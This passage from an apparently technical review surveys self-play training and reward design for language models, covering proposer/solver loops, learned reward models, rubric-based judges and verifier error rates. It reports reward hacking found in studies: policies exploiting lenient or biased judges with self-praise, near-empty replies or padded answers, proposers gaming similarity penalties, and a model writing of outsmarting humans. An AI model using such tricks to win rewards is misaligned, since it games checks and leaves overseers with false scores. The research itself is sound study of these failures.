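*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that use a search engine. A proposer writes questions that require different numbers of search steps, along with their answers, and a solver tries to answer them. The proposer learns from how well the solver does. The method uses no human-written questions, but both roles rely on the search engine and the pages it searches.

Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) trains a model to insert bugs into real code repositories and then fix them, with tests to define each bug. It doesn't need human-written bug reports or labeled tasks, but it still relies on programmers' past work because it requires existing, runnable repositories.

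### New wording, same problem

Once a proposer finds a type of question that earns a high reward, it tends to keep producing it. R-Zero penalizes similarly worded questions to prevent this, but it compares questions only within a batch, and rewording a question can avoid the penalty. For example, one question might ask how many of ten chickens and rabbits are rabbits if they have 28 legs in total, and another might ask how many of ten cars and motorcycles are cars if they have 28 wheels. The two can be written with few words in common, but the same pair of equations solves both.

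*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having GPT-4o compare new questions from R-Zero with the most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training, while the penalty for similar wording fell. Qwen3-4B's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 in the third round and dropped to 42.9 by the fifth, close to its initial 42.6. The 8-billion-parameter model's average fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

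Their remedy has another model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so that the chickens and the cars produce nearly the same code. The proposer then loses reward if a new question's program is similar to any in a memory of past questions. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data. With these changes, the smaller model improved through all five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory component. The solver still trained on majority-vote labels, so wrong labels can't be the only reason for R-Zero's decline.

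Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer stagnated almost immediately. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average score on the proposed questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. Most questions had become too easy for the filter, which rejected those with scores above 0.7. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so a developer tracking only those would have missed the change.

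Vocabulary dropout blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary, with a new selection for each batch. This keeps the proposer from repeating fixed phrases, because some of the words in them will soon be blocked. With 25% of tokens blocked, the larger solver's average over six benchmarks rose from 39.4% to 43.8%, but the smaller solver's fell from 38.3% to 36.5%. Blocking 15% raised the smaller solver's average to 39.3%.

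Mishra rewards unfamiliar subjects directly. His method, Prism, divides mathematics into 128 regions and multiplies the difficulty reward by

1 + 5·exp(−n / n̄)

where n is a running count of the questions in the region and n̄ is the average over all regions. The multiplier is 6 for an empty region, 2.84 for an average one and 1.25 for one with three times the average. It also favours questions on which about 75% of the solver's answers agree, where R-Zero favours 50%. Prism scored about 4 points higher than R-Zero on each of two benchmarks, AMC and Minerva Math.

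*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives the proposer an extra reward when several variants of the solver disagree. The variants can disagree because a question exercises different skills, but they would also disagree if the question were ambiguous.

### Labels get worse as questions get harder

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each of three rounds against GPT-4o's answers. The share that were correct fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. The questions had become harder, since the solver saved after the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

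The decline was steeper for Dineen and colleagues, who trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of majority votes. The share of these answers that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first round, depending on the setting, to 32–39% in the last.

More variety didn't solve this. In the final round with the larger model, ordinary R-Zero produced 510 questions of suitable difficulty, of which 163 had correct answers according to GPT-4.1-mini. With vocabulary dropout, it produced 1,408, of which 325 had correct answers. That doubled the number of correct examples but reduced their share from 32% to 23%.

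To separate the effect of variety from that of wrong labels, the researchers kept only questions whose answers GPT-5-mini had confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 38.2% over seven benchmarks when trained on questions from ordinary R-Zero, 41.3% when trained on questions from vocabulary dropout, and 30.1% without this training. Variety seems to help even when the answers are right, although the two sets gave identical results on MATH500 and the difference came mainly from two smaller benchmarks.

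### Checking tasks or checking answers

A self-play system can use ground truth to decide which tasks to train on, to score the answers, or both. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested these uses separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps to predict the output of Python programs that the model wrote. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

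The researchers varied three parts of the system.

- **The gate.** When it was on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any readable response could enter.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned a point for matching the interpreter's output, or else a reward equal to the share of its 16 rollouts that gave the same answer.
- **The proposer's reward.** This was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, measured either against the true output or against the output that the proposer claimed.

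Before training, the model scored about 14% on unseen Python tasks and 53% in the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
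| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, every run with the gate succeeded and every run without it collapsed, regardless of the rewards used. The artificial-language results come from 150 questions, so the small improvements could be chance, but the falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be chance.

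The runs without a gate failed for reasons that depended on the solver's reward. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, the policy learned to give the same answer in every rollout, which is the sharpening described earlier. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero. When the solver was rewarded for matching the true output, the pool filled with programs that had no fixed output, such as ones that depend on an ordering Python randomises. The proposer gets a high reward for these programs because the solver can't predict them, but the solver learns nothing from having its answers compared with one arbitrary output. In the artificial language, which doesn't allow such programs, solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy.

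Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tried can replace it. The gate still needs the interpreter to confirm that each task has an answer, but the experiment shows that the interpreter doesn't have to mark the answers. R-Zero has no equivalent check for questions in words, because agreement among the solver's answers can't establish that a question makes sense. The runs were also too short to rule out the late collapse seen in majority-vote training on fixed problems.

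### Why a better-informed proposer can do harm

With the gate off and agreement as the solver's reward, training surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which rollouts can easily agree. Because the solver is rewarded for agreement rather than correctness, it reaches a wrong consensus sooner. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards gave 67% accuracy.

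The evidence for the paradox is thin. It comes from how quickly one pair of Python runs collapsed, and both ended below 1%. In the artificial language, the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%. Still, the Python runs show that adding true answers to one part of the loop doesn't necessarily make the whole loop safer.

The researchers also let a fraction of the rejected programs through the gate, using claimed outputs and agreement for the rewards. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on unseen tasks fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy on unseen tasks was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but fell to 0.4% with 40%. Even with 40% admitted, the average over a broader mix of tests was slightly above its starting level, so a general benchmark score would not have revealed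 the collapse.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the beginning, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stops improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. When both rewards used true outputs, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Admitting faulty programs didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding new tasks from outside.

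### Safety observations

In the Llama version of Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues noticed several troubling passages of reasoning, which they call "uh-oh moments". In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that self-play needs human oversight even when people no longer write the tasks.

A few passages don't show that self-play caused the problem. A Llama model without this training may produce similar text, and the paper doesn't describe the model acting on what it wrote. But nobody reads most of the tasks. Absolute Zero also bases its reward on the final answer and its format, so training doesn't discourage such reasoning when the answer is correct.

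The system also runs code that the model wrote. Zhao and colleagues block a short list of Python packages, which guards against some accidents but offers little protection against a capable model. Pu and colleagues run each program in a separate sandboxed process with a ten-second limit.

Seed data can introduce bias. Mishra criticises R-Few, a relative of R-Zero that gives its proposer a small set of human-labelled examples, because the examples steer new questions towards their own topics. A loop that reuses its earlier questions as examples can amplify this bias, since topics common in one round become more likely in the next. The same process could strengthen a social or political slant in the seed data, and mathematics benchmarks wouldn't reveal it.

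### How accurate is "zero data"?

The phrase is roughly accurate if it means that nobody supplies a set of training tasks, but all of these systems still depend on outside material.

| System | Source of the answers | Material beyond the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | One trivial example program |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Human-written prompts |
| Prism | Majority vote | About 12,500 MATH problems, used to map the subject |
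| SPICE | Questions and answers based on documents | A collection of documents |
| Dr. Zero | Proposer, with a search engine | The search engine and its pages |
| SSR | Tests | Working code repositories |

The example program in Absolute Zero only returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop could start without it. They still chose the three kinds of task and wrote the prompts. Mishra acknowledges that Prism isn't strictly free of data.

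Pretraining is a much bigger qualification. AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of the game, whereas these models have already learned from human-written mathematics and code. Qwen and Llama gained different amounts, which suggests that the starting model matters a great deal, as it did in the single-problem experiments.

As with majority-vote training, developers need labelled problems to know when to stop. In the R-Zero experiments by Huang and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three.

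## Judges, rubrics and learned reward models in place of answer keys

If a parent types "My baby has a fever" into a chatbot, many different replies could be good. A Python interpreter can't check them, and a majority vote can't rank them because free-text replies rarely match. The same is true of essays, legal opinions and explanations of a research topic. To train on such tasks, developers either fit a reward model to people's preferences or have an existing language model judge each response. Training then rewards the policy for any response that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

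### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The logistic formula that turns people's choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For responses a and b to a prompt x, its full form is

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(x, a) / (e^r(x, a) + e^r(x, b)) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Training fits the scores r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all pairs, where a is the preferred response. For each pair, the gradient with respect to the score difference is 1 − σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). This is 0.27 if the preferred response is one point ahead and 0.73 if it is one point behind, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence on training.

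Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). A language model computes φ, a list of numbers, from the prompt x and response y, and η contains the weights to be learned. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, φ has 4,096 entries.

This version shows why a small set of comparisons is a problem. Each comparison constrains the weights only through the difference between the two lists. A thousand comparisons can cover at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the weights can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting the fit. The data therefore can't determine how to score responses that differ in those directions. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, and pretraining helps it make reasonable guesses about familiar kinds of text, but those guesses are least reliable for text unlike anything the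 annotators saw.

A reward model may also learn coincidences in a small dataset. If the better response happened to be the longer one in most pairs, the model may learn to reward length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the features that preference models tend to overfit.

### Over-optimization

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Early in training, the policy can usually raise its score by producing better responses. Once those improvements run out, exploiting the reward model's errors may be the easiest way to raise the score further.

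Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for learned reward models in 2023. They found that true quality rises, peaks and then declines as the policy optimises the proxy reward, as Yang, Guo and colleagues recount in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Later researchers combined several reward models, averaged their weights or separated out the effect of length. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), combining reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. The KL penalty also helps, though it limits how much the policy can learn.

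New comparisons of the current policy's responses would correct some of the errors, but annotators would have to keep supplying them throughout training.

### Preferences written by AI

A language model can make the comparisons instead, as one did for DeepSeek-R1's 66,000 preference pairs. Yu and colleagues list Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback as projects that used strong models to produce preferences and critiques in bulk. In another method, OAIF, a model labels pairs of responses from the current policy during training, so the labels cover the policy's output as it changes.

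Using a model as a judge relieves the shortage of labels, but the labels inherit the judge's biases. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two effective votes. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

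### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. It lists criteria for one particular prompt, and a judge model decides whether the response meets each of them. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. In their experiments, essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and warnings about likely mistakes 0.9.

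One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man should receive in the first four hours if his blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 units per litre. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table shows how two invented responses score on a slightly reworded version of the rubric. One recommends all 780 units and shows its working, while the other takes two sentences to recommend 150 and explain why.

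| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs care | 0.3 | Yes | No |
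| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. A strict judge gives the full-dose response 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38, and the safe one 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. A lenient judge might mark the fourth criterion as met because the calculation is there, even though the reduced dose is missing. The dangerous full-dose response then scores 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51, which is more than the safe one. If a group contained only these two rollouts, GRPO would give the dangerous response an advantage of +1 and the safe one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

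The rubric has a different weakness. Even a judge that applied it perfectly would give a reward of 1 to a response that met all seven criteria and also recommended an unnecessary, harmful drug.

### Rubrics with and without reference answers

Having physicians write rubrics is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of theirs. They tested the effect on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 conversations and evaluated it on another 1,000.

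| How the judge scored responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rating guided by a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rating guided by a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rating guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

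When a model was given a good answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones. Without that answer, its rubrics did only 0.3 points better than showing the judge a reference answer directly. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Rubrics save some expert work because a model can turn one expert answer into a whole list of criteria, but the best results still depended on having that answer.

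In a separate comparison, removing the warnings about likely mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

### Judges that misapply a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often cheaper judges disagree with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The percentages are shares of all verdicts.

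| Judge | Wrongly accepted, medical | Wrongly rejected, medical | Wrongly accepted, science | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges erred mostly by marking unmet criteria as met. GPT-4o-mini's figure for science is worse than it looks, because most of the criteria were unmet to begin with. If the untrained model met about 30% of them, the judge accepted more than a quarter of the ones the model failed to meet.

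The panel's labels are not ground truth either. On a separate set with expert labels, its members scored about 80 on macro-F1, a combined accuracy measure, as did GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Against expert labels, the weak judge was therefore closer to the strong one than the table suggests. Judges differ more on harder cases. Gupta and Joshi report that on the more difficult half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where chance is 50%.

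Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and measured what share of that credit the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

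The policy trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench. Its score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact peaks might differ in another run.

They also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36%, the response met only some of a criterion's several requirements, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the response only implied what the criterion required, and in 29% it gave a related idea or was only on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

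To detect the decline without a costly panel, Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks while the policy is learning to meet the criteria unaided. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

### How policies exploit a judge

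Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted biases, adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after between 68 and 478 steps. It learned sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, presumably because training reinforced the two together. The model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training and 47.4% after ordinary training, but only 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus.

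Gupta and Joshi describe a much cruder weakness in some judges, which approve responses with almost no content. Generic openings or single symbols raised the average rate of wrong approvals to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became just an opening phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Training the judge to reject known triggers prevented these collapses, but a new search found other triggers that the retrained judges still approved 9% to 31% of the time.

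Judges that reason before they decide are harder to exploit, but any exploitation can be harder to detect. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as a check. Such responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

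A developer can also make the rubric less predictable during training. Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They remove the same criteria for all rollouts on a prompt so that the rewards remain comparable. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the policy on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

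| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% of criteria removed | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% of criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slows the decline but barely changes the peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given better results than continuing with either version, but finding that point requires regular checks by a better judge.

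### Rubrics that omit what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the frontier panel compare the policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. The same three models judged both times, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

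On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something and only 8.6% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead.

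When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to penalise padding and pay special attention to false claims, which may have widened the gap. On HealthBench, where criteria about errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight, the trained policy's overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The strong judge doesn't give credit for criteria that the response fails to meet, but it still applies the same incomplete list. Correcting the remaining loss requires changing the rubric or how its criteria combine into a reward.

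### How the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines rewards that combine criteria in a weighted sum, where passing several easy criteria can make up for failing an important one. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

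They then trained Qwen3-4B and scored it on two sets of criteria. Coverage uses detailed criteria like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
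| Weighted sum, with responses limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The version with rewritten groups met both criteria in 5,300 characters.

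Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way criteria are combined itself matters. But every trained version remained well below the original model. One reason is that the group scores are still added together. In the bicarbonate example, if the three criteria about safe treatment formed one group and the four about the calculation formed another, a lenient judge would still give the dangerous response 0.51 and the safe one 0.49.

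The damage also depends on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, where judges without a rubric also preferred the trained policy. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Reward models for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step seven, the reward model can reward the first six steps and mark the seventh as the mistake. This gives the policy much more information per rollout, but someone has to label the steps. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection, are wrong. Yu and colleagues describe CoVo, a method that needs no step labels. It relies on the observation that correct lines of reasoning tend to converge on one answer while incorrect ones scatter,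 so, like majority voting, it is unreliable when a model is consistently wrong.

Policies exploit these models too. After training a policy against one process reward model, researchers rephrased its responses and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 71% to 31% after training with a process reward model as the main reward.

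Restricting the process reward model to groups in which every rollout had the wrong final answer avoided that failure. Such groups would otherwise provide no learning signal, so the step scores add information without overriding the answer check.

### The probability of a reference answer

Sometimes a developer has a reference answer but no reliable program to compare it with the policy's response. The policy's own probabilities can take the place of that program. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning z, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer y*:

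r = π(y* | x, z)

VeriFree sets the reward to the probability that the model gives the reference answer after its reasoning, so a probability of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.6. Sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so the average is the same if there is only one correct answer. VeriFree avoids the randomness of sampling the answer. Its rewards also vary continuously, so a group of rollouts can provide a signal even when none of them would have produced the right answer.

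A long reference answer gives a small reward because its probability is the product of its token probabilities. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.12. RLPR uses the average token probability instead, which here is 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, this measure ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model acting as verifier.

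Both rewards still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "heart attack" and the reasoning leads the policy towards the synonym "myocardial infarction", the reward may be low. Adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly. The problem is worse for open-ended advice, where a good reply may share few sentences with the reference.

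## How errors in the reward change what is learned

Reward errors include false negatives, such as too little credit for a correct paraphrase, and false positives, such as a judge's approval of an empty reply. The answer matchers and test suites used in ordinary RLVR make both kinds of error too. The harm depends more on whether the policy can learn to produce responses that trigger a verifier's errors than on how often the verifier errs.

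### The noise model

Suppose that a verifier accepts a share a of incorrect responses and rejects a share b of correct ones, and that these errors are random. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and an incorrect one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the policy learns from this difference and not from the overall level of reward. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, correct responses earn 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, correct responses earn 0.5 and incorrect ones 0.6. J is then −0.1, and training makes wrong answers more likely.

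GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which makes errors more harmful on hard problems. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the verifier with J = 0.7 reduces this gap from 2.00 to 1.41. At a pass rate of 5%, it reduces the gap from 4.59 to 2.05, a loss of more than half. False positives cause most of the extra loss. Only 30% of the rewarded rollouts are correct at that pass rate, and the share falls to 7% at a pass rate of 1%.

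Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this model to predict the course of GRPO training. In the simplest case, the policy chooses between one right and one wrong way of answering, and the probability p of the wrong one changes as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Random errors that leave J above zero should therefore cost time but not final accuracy, and the researchers estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

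With a KL penalty, training instead settles where the penalty and the reward balance. A lower J reduces the accuracy at that point, and longer training can't recover the lost accuracy.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They flipped the verdicts on individual rollouts at random and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of unseen problems.

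| J | False positives | False negatives | Unseen problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning moved in the predicted direction throughout. The prediction about final accuracy is neither confirmed nor refuted, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training ended.

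The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome even when errors are random. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts better results without false negatives, and that setting did worse. The standard deviation, σ, explains the difference better. At the model's starting pass rate, J/σ is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone, although the gap is smaller with groups of eight rollouts.

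### Which way verifiers err

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that matchers accept are correct, but matchers accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of the correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because they differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation.

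A matcher's settings can matter as much as the choice of matcher. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. Matchers also occasionally accept wrong answers. One accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more.

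Test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured pass@k fell by as much as 19% to 29%. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected, though on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong. Researchers who searched for wrong fixes that pass the existing tests found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Tests written by models, as noted earlier, tend instead to reject correct programs.

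On MATH500, one rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If these errors were random, the second verifier would mainly slow training. But a policy may learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the error rate then rises during training.

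### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO. For randomly chosen questions, they reversed the rewards of all four rollouts. When they did this for 40% of questions, J was 0.2, but accuracy on MATH500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, J was zero and training failed.

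This is weaker evidence of tolerance of reward errors than it seems. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. The model still peaked at 70.2%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the gain on this benchmark evidently didn't require correct rewards, as in the single-problem experiments.

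Reversing a whole group does less damage than reversing single rollouts. When every reward r in a group becomes 1 − r, every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is

(1 − 2q) · A

where A is the correct one. With q at 0.2, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size, at least before clipping. Reversing single rollouts instead scrambles the comparison between right and wrong answers within the group.

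In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared these cases by training Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems. With correct rewards, the model's final score on 90 other problems was 0.884. With a 10% error rate, it was 0.883 when errors reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed single rollouts and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. These results don't support Lv and colleagues' claim that reversing single outputs has minimal impact on final performance, but the evidence is thin because the two lowest scores each come from two runs. The tolerance for whole-group errors is also uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the average loss was under a point, but the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

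Some models perform much worse than J predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, random reward flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about six points.

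Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an exception in the opposite direction, gaining 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. What a model learned in pretraining can evidently outweigh the effect of J in either direction.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

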